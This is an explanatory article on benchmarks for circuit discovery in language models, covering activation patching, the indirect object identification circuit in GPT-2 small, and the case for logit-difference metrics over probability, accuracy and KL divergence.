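# Benchmarks for circuit discovery in language models: clean and corrupted prompts and logit-difference metrics

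## What is a circuit, and what does a test for finding one contain?

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a language model that produces one particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. Researchers deliberately choose narrow behaviours to study. For example, a language model will usually continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers want to know which of its parts pick out that name, and how. This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is the field's standard example.

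To check a proposed circuit, or to compare a new method for finding circuits with older ones, researchers need matched pairs of prompts, a number that measures the behaviour, and a rule for scoring the result. A benchmark fixes these in advance so that results from different groups are comparable.

### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

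p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Almost every current language model is a transformer, and circuit research mostly relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept separately at each token position. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers each compute an output from the current total and add it back, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones. The more closely a key matches the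 query, the more of the value vector at that key's position goes into the head's output. An MLP layer is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the total at the final position into logits.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

Because every component reads from a shared sum, researchers can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one component's output to another. A head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term of the sum, and indirectly, through its effects on the layers in between. So each node has an edge to every node downstream.

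GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the model that circuit researchers have studied most. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer, which makes 158 nodes including the input and the output. There are many more edges than nodes, partly because each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) therefore uses three edges to connect each earlier node to a head. Counting this way gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report the same total in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

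A researcher can also draw a more detailed graph of the same model, using single neurons as nodes or giving each component a separate node at every token position. With separate nodes for each position, the graph in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* has about 593,000 edges on average for GPT-2 small on one version of the IOI task, and more than 25 million for the larger Llama-3-8B.

A circuit is a subgraph of a model, meaning a subset of its nodes and edges, that someone claims produces one behaviour. The term comes from research on vision models, where *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it for sets of features, such as curve detectors, and the weights that connect them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied it to whole components of a language model and defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Hanna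 and colleagues make this definition more precise by requiring the smallest subgraph that still behaves like the full model on the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit more cautiously as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and accepts that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success. This caution seems right, because "the circuit" for a task suggests that there is exactly one, and the procedures below do not guarantee that.

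### Activation patching in three runs

To find out whether a component matters, researchers change its activation (the output it computes on a given prompt) and watch what happens to the prediction. The usual technique is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", which calls for "Paris". The procedure takes three runs, in the order that Zhang and Nanda (2023) set out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

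1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the Colosseum prompt and saves the activations of the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in the Louvre prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the Louvre prompt again but overwrites one component, say the MLP layer at a certain depth, with its saved value from the Colosseum run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

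If the patched run moves the prediction from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats the third run for each component to map where the effect is large.

The pair controls for whatever its two prompts share. Both are in English and both state a location, so a component that responds only to the language will have nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching it will have almost no effect. If the second prompt were the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark would stay the same and patching would locate components that respond to the language instead. Patching traces a difference between two prompts, so much of benchmark design concerns the choice of the second one.

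### Noising, denoising and logic gates

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. It tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising is the reverse. The researcher copies activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checks whether the model stops predicting "Rome", which tests whether the component is necessary.

The two are not symmetric. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed a component C, and only C connects to the output. Here, 1 means that a component carries the clean signal, and 0 means that it carries the corrupted signal.

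| Gate | Noising A alone (B stays at 1) | Denoising A alone (B stays at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0; the behaviour breaks and A shows up | 1 AND 0 = 0; nothing returns and A stays hidden |
| C = A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1; nothing breaks and A stays hidden | 1 OR 0 = 1; the behaviour returns and A shows up |

The same holds for B. Patching C has an effect in all four cases, so a researcher who patches in the wrong direction finds only C out of the three components.

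Real models contain both structures. A head that needs an earlier head's output to do its work behaves like part of an AND gate. OR gates appear wherever there is redundancy. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the right name to the output mainly when the experimenter knocks out the heads that normally do so. Such backups weaken the evidence from noising but don't erase it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% detectable.

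Denoising can also miss earlier components of a circuit. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", since the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution. This experiment finds a cross-section of the circuit but doesn't identify the head.

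Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalized the gate example. They added an ADDER gate, whose inputs each contribute a share of the effect, and proved that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. Most discovery methods use noising, so they tend to leave out redundant paths. Searching for small circuits has the same effect. When either of two paths is enough to reproduce the behaviour, a method that looks for the smallest adequate circuit is likely to drop one, and which one it drops may vary by chance between runs. Chen and colleagues propose using both noising and denoising and comparing the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find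 belong to ADDER gates.

### Ways of switching a component off

Ablation means switching a component off, and there are several ways to do it. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, which is the same operation as noising.

Setting a component's output to zero is an arbitrary choice, because later components may depend on its average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason, and used means instead. But a mean can also be a value that the component would never produce on a real prompt, which is the usual argument for resampling. Some papers use other terms for these methods, such as "interchange intervention" for patching between prompts and "causal tracing"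 for some forms of denoising.

### The parts of a circuit task

Hanna and colleagues define a task as a set of minimal pairs, each with a clean and a corrupted prompt, together with a metric. In their subject-verb agreement task, the clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by a plural verb such as "are", while the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet" should be followed by a singular verb such as "is". The metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus the probability of verbs that do not. Many other tasks, including IOI, use the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

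The model must also be able to do the task, because there is little point in searching it for the circuit behind a skill it lacks. On the test prompts of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2 small answers 92% of IOI prompts correctly but only 6% of simple four-way multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object.

A benchmark also needs a standard of success, and researchers have used two. One is agreement with a known circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) took circuits that people had already worked out by hand and checked which of their edges an algorithm recovered. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the algorithm kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers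 had found all 68 by hand. This standard is easy to interpret, but it assumes that the known circuit is right. The best-known one, the IOI circuit, failed the hardest test that Wang and colleagues themselves devised for it.

The other standard is faithfulness, which compares the circuit with the full model and needs no answer key. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt, ablates every edge outside the circuit, and checks that the metric barely moves. In the procedure of Hanna and colleagues, the input to a node v becomes

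Σ_u [ i_uv · z_u + (1 − i_uv) · z′_u ]

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes u, i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, z_u is the output of u in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run, and with none it is equivalent to the corrupted run. The two standards can disagree. Hanna and colleagues compared two fast methods whose circuits both shared most of their nodes with reference circuits, and one method's circuits were nevertheless more faithful than the other's. They concluded that overlap cannot stand in for faithfulness.

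### Where the design came from

The matched pairs used in circuit research come from linguistics, where a minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, with one acceptable and the other not. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested an older type of network on sentence beginnings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular but the verb must be plural. When trained specifically to predict the verb's number, the network made errors on 0.4% of sentences with a singular subject and no noun between it and the verb, and on 6.5% when the last noun before the verb was plural. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) used templates to generate 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and checked whether a model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The two sentences in a pair have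 nearly the same words and length, so those factors cannot explain much of the difference in probability.

Such tests show a model's preference but not which parts of the model produce it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for those parts in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using a method from causal statistics that separates a treatment's direct effect from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Their treatment was changing the prompt from "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", which raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from about 0.14 to about 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt and set individual neurons or attention heads to the values they take with "man". This is activation patching, though they did not use the term, and it showed that a small part of the network carried much of the effect.

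In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the denoising form of this approach to study factual recall. They added random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted the answer "Seattle", and then restored one clean internal state at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

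These experiments located important components but did not assemble them into a complete mechanism. Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues tried to do so for IOI, working backwards from the logits by hand, and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. This manual work would be hard to repeat for larger models, and in 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The algorithm starts from the full graph and moves from the output towards the input. It replaces each edge's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt, and permanently deletes the edge if the model's output distribution changes by less than a set threshold. The researcher still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the graph's level of detail. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC and the two methods they compared it with were all very sensitive to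 the choice of corrupted prompts.

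## How is the indirect object task built, and why is it the standard test?

Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification because it occurs in real language and a very short procedure can solve it. The procedure picks whichever of the sentence's two names is not the subject of the last clause. To study the task, they wrote a generator that keeps this sentence structure fixed and varies the rest of the wording.

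### Building a prompt

The generator starts from 15 templates, of which this is one:

"After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]"

It fills the template as follows.

1. It picks two names at random from a list of 100 English first names, say John for [B] and Mary for [A]. John is the subject and appears twice. Mary is the indirect object.
2. It picks a place and an object from a hand-made list of 20 common words, say "store" and "drink".
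3. It sets the order of the names in the opening clause. If the subject comes first, the names in the full sentence run B, A, B, A, and the prompt begins "After John and Mary". Swapping the first two gives the ABBA order, "After Mary and John". The rest of the sentence is the same in both.
4. It cuts off the last name, which is the answer. Here that is "Mary" in either order.

In most of the templates, one person gives another an object. Two templates have neither an object nor a place. In these, the pair "had a long argument", and the prompt ends with one of them saying something to the other. With 15 templates, two orders and 9,900 ordered pairs of names, the generator can produce 297,000 different prompts without changing the place or the object.

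Every name, place and object is a single token. Wang and colleagues computed the averages for their mean ablations separately for each template and each position. This works only if a given position always holds the same part of the sentence, and a two-token name would shift every later word by one position.

### How well GPT-2 small does

Across 100,000 generated prompts, GPT-2 small gave IO a higher logit than S in 99.3% of cases, and the mean logit difference was 3.56. A difference of 3.56 on a single prompt means that the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The mean probability of IO was only 49%, because the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, including other words that could continue the sentence, such as "his" or "the".

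Scores are lower when the model has to produce the name itself. Mueller and colleagues report 92% when the model generates its most likely continuation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a similar rule on 300 prompts of their own and got 79.7%. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody handed over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Their rule counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose the wrong person. But the difference between objects does show that the words in the slots are less interchangeable than they were designed to be.

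Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports that GPT-2 small prefers IO to S on only 57% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with other results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which reuses the original templates in an equal mix of ABBA and BABA, describes the model as near perfect when measured by logit difference. So Xu's figure probably reflects something particular to Xu's setup.

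### The algorithm and the heads that carry it out

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model does something equivalent to this:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the logits to find the heads responsible, using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. Path patching replaces a head's output only along paths that reach one chosen receiver without passing through other heads. The replacement values came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. The first receiver was the final output. The inputs of the heads that directly affected it became the next receivers, and the search continued in this way towards the start of the model.

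In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Previous token heads and induction heads supply the same information by a second route. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". Induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went" because it followed the same name earlier. Induction heads usually help a model continue a sequence it has already seen, but here their output points to the earlier name.

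The S-inhibition heads bring this information to the last word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. They attend mainly to the second "John", and their output changes the name movers' queries so that these heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by calculating what each of the three name movers would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

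What do the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers to avoid, the name "John" or the place where it stood? To find out, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered prompts. Reversing only the position information took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". Replacing only the name information with that of a random name left it at 2.45, and reversing both gave −3.16. A simple sum fits the results with a mean error of 7% of the original difference:

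logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

S_pos is 1 when the position information is original and −1 when it is reversed. S_tok is 1 when the name information is original, −1 when it is reversed, and 0 when the name is random. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name, which the three-step algorithm leaves out.

The full circuit has 26 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero. S1+1 is the token after the first mention of the subject, and END is the last token of the prompt.

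| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies |

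The table lists no MLP layers because Wang and colleagues left all of them running. Knocking out any single one after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit describes how information moves between words, and relies on whatever the MLP layers do at each word without explaining it.

### Negative and backup name movers

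The last two classes have caused the most trouble for later measurements. Negative name movers attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but lower its logit, so removing them raises the logit difference. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later showed that these heads attend to whichever name the name movers are promoting and suppress it. When the experimenters replaced the name movers' contribution to these heads' input with its value from a three-name prompt, the heads attended almost equally to IO and S1. Removing the name movers therefore also weakens the suppression.

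Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They knocked out all three known name movers at once to check for any they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They kept the eight compensating heads with the largest effects, using a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, one prefers the subject's first mention, and one attends to the subject's second mention and lowers the subject's logit.

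This compensation can hide an important head from a standard test. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured every head in GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, on 1,000 prompt pairs. Denoising name mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head. Noising it lowered the difference by only 0.29, which ranked it 12th. The four backup heads that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising, and between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising gave scores near zero to the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, because the corrupted prompts had no repeated name for them to detect. Scoring heads one at a time by either method will therefore misrank some members of the published circuit.

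It is still unclear how accurate the term "backup" is. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) shifted the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in graded steps towards their values on a prompt with the two names exchanged. At each step they measured the contribution of ten later heads, nine of them from the published circuit. For seven of the ten, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line and in the opposite direction to the name movers. A head that switches on only when the name movers are knocked out should show a bend instead. They conclude that these heads already oppose the name movers in the intact model, and that knocking out the name movers merely releases this opposition. The evidence comes from ten heads in one small model, and head 10.7 accounts for most of the effect.

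Two of the published backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded in this test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that 10.1 had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Head 11.2 fits the label better in their data because it hurt the task in the intact model and helped once the name movers were gone. The eight backup heads are the least certain part of the list of 26, which matters when scoring a discovery method against it.

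### Repeating the other name

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary was tired", between the two clauses. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about the subject.

| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean IO probability | S preferred to IO |
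|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra sentence distracts the model. An extra "John" even helps slightly. The result supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, and it matches a prediction about behaviour that came from studying the model's parts.

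When both names are repeated, the three-step algorithm discards both, so a model that did nothing else should do no better than chance. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 77% of the time, which the algorithm doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand what happens on these prompts, where the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary". They add that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

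### Why researchers keep using it

The task is popular partly for practical reasons. The prompt contains two candidate answers, which gives an obvious wrong answer to compare with the right one. Both are single tokens, so one pass through the model is enough to score a prompt. Small models can do the task, so experiments need little compute. The generator can also produce matched pairs easily by changing only the names. Such pairs are much harder to make for ordinary datasets. In *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe constructing well-formed pairs as the bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few established tasks.

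Other tasks could have most of these advantages, but they mostly lack a circuit that people have worked out by hand, with a named role for each head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the IOI circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. They trust it because its discoverers knocked out whole groups of heads together, which revealed the backup heads, while most later work has relied on scoring components one at a time.

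Several papers from 2026 use the circuit in this way. *S^3martCirc* reports the percentage of the circuit's nodes that each discovery method recovers when allowed to select 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* takes the published head groups as its reference circuit. *Circuit Condensation*, which trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer components, uses the same groups to check that training preserves the known mechanism and not just the accuracy.

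Researchers also use the task partly because earlier papers did. *IBCircuit* (2026) chose IOI and Greater-Than for this reason, to allow a fair comparison, and each paper that does the same gives the next one more reason to follow. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) ran IOI as one of five tasks, on GPT-2 small and the newer Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### The case against

Mueller and colleagues included IOI in their benchmark because it is so well studied, but warned that returning to the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". A research group that tests its ideas on IOI and publishes those that work best will end up with methods that suit IOI but may not suit other tasks. Seven of the 13 discovery algorithms in Seth and colleagues' library have so far been validated only on GPT-2 and IOI.

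Mueller and colleagues' private test set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data, which prevents a method from being tuned to particular words but not to the task. Researchers had hardly studied two of their four tasks, which helps with the second problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that even within IOI, a circuit found on one variant often fails on another.

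Another weakness is that the answer key belongs to a single trained network. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those the same heads produce at the last token of another prompt, and checked whether the model switched to the other prompt's answer. A set passed if this worked more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in random seed, needed two each, although all six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. Across ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, one head was enough in two runs, while the smallest set they found in another run had five.

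Xu found a similar spread among three models with about a billion active parameters each, all of which prefer IO to S on at least 99.6% of prompts. Xu selected heads by what they attend to and then removed them in groups. In Pythia 1B, removing the previous token heads lowered accuracy the most, by 82 percentage points, while removing the name movers slightly improved it. The S-inhibition heads mattered most in OLMo 1B, and the name movers mattered most in OLMoE 1B-7B. The published list of 26 heads can therefore be used to test a method on GPT-2 small, but not on another model.

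## Why measure behaviour with the logit difference?

Most of the evidence about the IOI circuit comes from the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues also reported the probability of "Mary", but they used the logit difference to find the circuit's heads and to test the finished circuit. It remains the usual choice for tasks with one right and one wrong answer. Which heads appear to matter can depend on the measure used, even for the same behaviour.

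### From logits to odds

The softmax formula gives p(IO) = exp(z_IO) / Z and p(S) = exp(z_S) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z_v) over the whole vocabulary. Z is the same in both, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

p(IO) / p(S) = exp(z_IO) / exp(z_S) = exp(z_IO − z_S)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

z_IO − z_S = log [ p(IO) / p(S) ]

The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds between the two names, and the logits of all other words cancel out. GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 corresponds to odds of 35 to 1, since exp(3.56) is about 35. At those odds, a model limited to these two names would produce "Mary" 97% of the time. A difference of zero means that the names are equally likely, a negative difference means that "John" is more likely, and every additional 0.69 doubles the odds of "Mary" over "John".

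The mean logit difference over many prompts corresponds to the geometric mean of the odds. For example, if the difference is 1 on one prompt and 6.12 on another, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and 455 to 1. The mean difference is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, while the ordinary mean of the odds is about 229 to 1. The mean difference can also hide prompts that the model gets wrong, so it helps to report the share of prompts with a positive difference as well.

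### Adding up the contributions of components

The logit difference suits circuit research because of how a transformer produces its logits. At the last position, the residual stream r is the sum of the embedding e, the output a_h of every attention head and the output m_l of every MLP layer. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the logit of a token is the dot product of r with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. With w_IO and w_S as the vectors for the two names,

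z_IO − z_S = (w_IO − w_S) · r = (w_IO − w_S) · e + Σ_h (w_IO − w_S) · a_h + Σ_l (w_IO − w_S) · m_l

Each term is the direct contribution of one component, and the terms add up to the logit difference. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. If a head's output has a dot product of 3 with the vector for "Mary" and 1 with the vector for "John", the head contributes 2. If both products are 3, it contributes nothing, even if it strongly promotes names in general.

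The method also works outside language. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it to a transformer that predicts the rank of elliptic curves, using the difference between the logits for two ranks. The attention heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits, so most of it came from the MLP layers.

The rescaling step is layer normalization. Before the unembedding, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Only the division stops the contributions from adding up, because the standard deviation depends on all the components together. If a researcher holds the standard deviation at its value from the original run, the contributions still add up, apart from a constant. But removing a component changes the standard deviation, and if it shrinks by 10%, every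 other contribution grows by about 11%. Wang and colleagues left out the rescaling when they compared what heads wrote with where those heads attended. They had tried approximating it, but this was complicated and gave similar results.

A component's direct contribution also omits its effects through later components. The S-inhibition heads matter because they change what the name movers attend to, so most of their effect on the logits is indirect. Activation patching captures both direct and indirect effects because everything downstream of the patch runs again. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) separates the two. It first measures the total effect of patching a component. To get the direct effect, it starts again from the corrupted run and replaces only that component's term in the residual stream with its clean value, just before the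 final layer normalization. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives the indirect effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit for a transformer because a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit but not to a probability. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the rest of the model does. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. For example, raising a token's logit by 2 takes its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% to only 99.9%.

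They acknowledge exceptions, such as components whose output depends on the logit difference already in the residual stream. The negative name movers seem to be an example, since they suppress whichever name earlier heads have promoted.

### How other measures respond to the same changes

The table shows how the measures differ for a made-up model with a three-word vocabulary. In the first row, the logits are 3 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 2 for "the". The other rows change some of these logits.

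| Change | Logits (Mary, John, the) | Logit difference | log p(Mary) | p(Mary) | p(Mary) − p(John) | Top word | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | −0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | Mary | 0 |
| Both names up by 1 | 4, 2, 2 | 2 | −0.24 | 0.79 | 0.68 | Mary | 0.08 |
| Both names down by 2 | 1, −1, 2 | 2 | −1.35 | 0.26 | 0.22 | the | 0.45 |
| John up by 1 | 3, 2, 2 | 1 | −0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | Mary | 0.05 |

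Only the last change affects the choice between the two names, and only that change alters the logit difference. The other two affect how likely the model is to say a name at all. This is Zhang and Nanda's main argument for the metric. A head that raises the logits of all names may be important to the model, but it doesn't help pick out the indirect object. A researcher who measured the probability of "Mary" could still include that head in the IOI circuit.

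The last column shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this example, it is smallest for the one change that concerns the task. The next table gives the formula for each measure, with its main strength and weakness.

| Measure | Formula | Strength | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | z_IO − z_S | Contributions add up; a boost to both names cancels | Misses a loss of both names to other words; depends on the wrong answer chosen |
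| Single logit | z_IO | Contributions add up | Has no fixed zero; rises when all names rise |
| Log probability | log p(IO) | Registers proportional changes, even in tiny probabilities | Flattens near p = 1; mixes the choice of name with the choice to say a name |
| Probability | p(IO) | Easy to interpret | Cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the same push has different effects |
| Probability difference | p(IO) − p(S) | Extends to tasks with many right answers | Depends on the starting point, as probability does |
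| Accuracy | Share of prompts where the right answer comes first | Measures success at the task itself | Partial effects disappear |
| KL divergence | Σ_v p_clean(v) · log [ p_clean(v) / p(v) ] | Covers the whole output | Includes changes unrelated to the task |

In the KL formula, p_clean is the model's output on the clean prompt, and p is the output of the run under test. A single logit has no fixed zero, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda find that using a single logit as the metric still often works in practice.

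Their example from GPT-2 medium shows several of these failures. They patched the model at successive layers on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produced a jump in the probability of the right answer. After that, the probability and the log probability levelled off, although the model's confidence could still have grown. The rank of the right answer changed abruptly around layer 15, when that answer overtook the last competing words, but did not reflect the other changes.

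Measures that depend on a threshold can also give one component all the credit for an effect that several share. Suppose that three heads each add 1 to a logit difference that starts at −2.5. Restoring the first two raises it to −0.5, so the model still prefers the wrong name. Restoring the third raises it to 0.5, and the model's answer becomes correct. Accuracy gives all the credit to whichever head is restored last, even though all three contribute equally. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using accuracy to explore a model, but consider it more suitable for confirming that a finished circuit gets the answer right.

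### Tasks with many right answers

The logit difference needs one right token and one wrong one, which some tasks don't have. On the Greater-Than task, a prompt about a war that began in 1745 has 54 acceptable two-digit endings, from 46 to 99. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) follows the convention of using the logit difference for tasks with single-token answers, such as IOI, and the probability difference for the others.

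Zhang and Nanda instead added up the logits of all the later years and subtracted the logits of all the earlier ones. Unlike the logit difference, this score can change when the probabilities don't. There are 54 later endings but only 45 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit raises the score by 9. Dividing each sum by the number of years in it would fix this. Another option is the logarithm of the ratio of the right answers' total probability to the wrong answers' total probability. Z cancels there too, but the result is no longer a sum of contributions from separate components.

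Answers longer than one token raise a similar problem. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores only the first token of a multi-token answer such as a country name, as earlier releases of its tasks did. This works if the first tokens differ. If the two answers were "South Africa" and "South Korea", and both began with the token "South", the logit difference would always be zero.

### The case for KL divergence

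KL divergence requires no choice of right and wrong answers, so in principle it works for any task. It also counts any departure from the full model's output as an error, in either direction. With the logit difference, a circuit that includes the name movers but leaves out the negative name movers can score higher than the full model, and so appear more than complete. Heimersheim and Nanda say that Conmy and colleagues proposed KL divergence for this reason, but point out that it also picks up a lot of variation that a researcher may not care about. Its gradient is zero at the clean run, which causes problems for some gradient-based discovery methods.

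KL divergence can also cause numerical problems. "Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs" reports infinite values for Pythia-160M because rounding turned some very small probabilities into exactly zero. The paper therefore presents results only for logit and probability differences, though its experiments with KL divergence led to the same general conclusions. Calculating log probabilities directly from the logits should avoid most such zeros.

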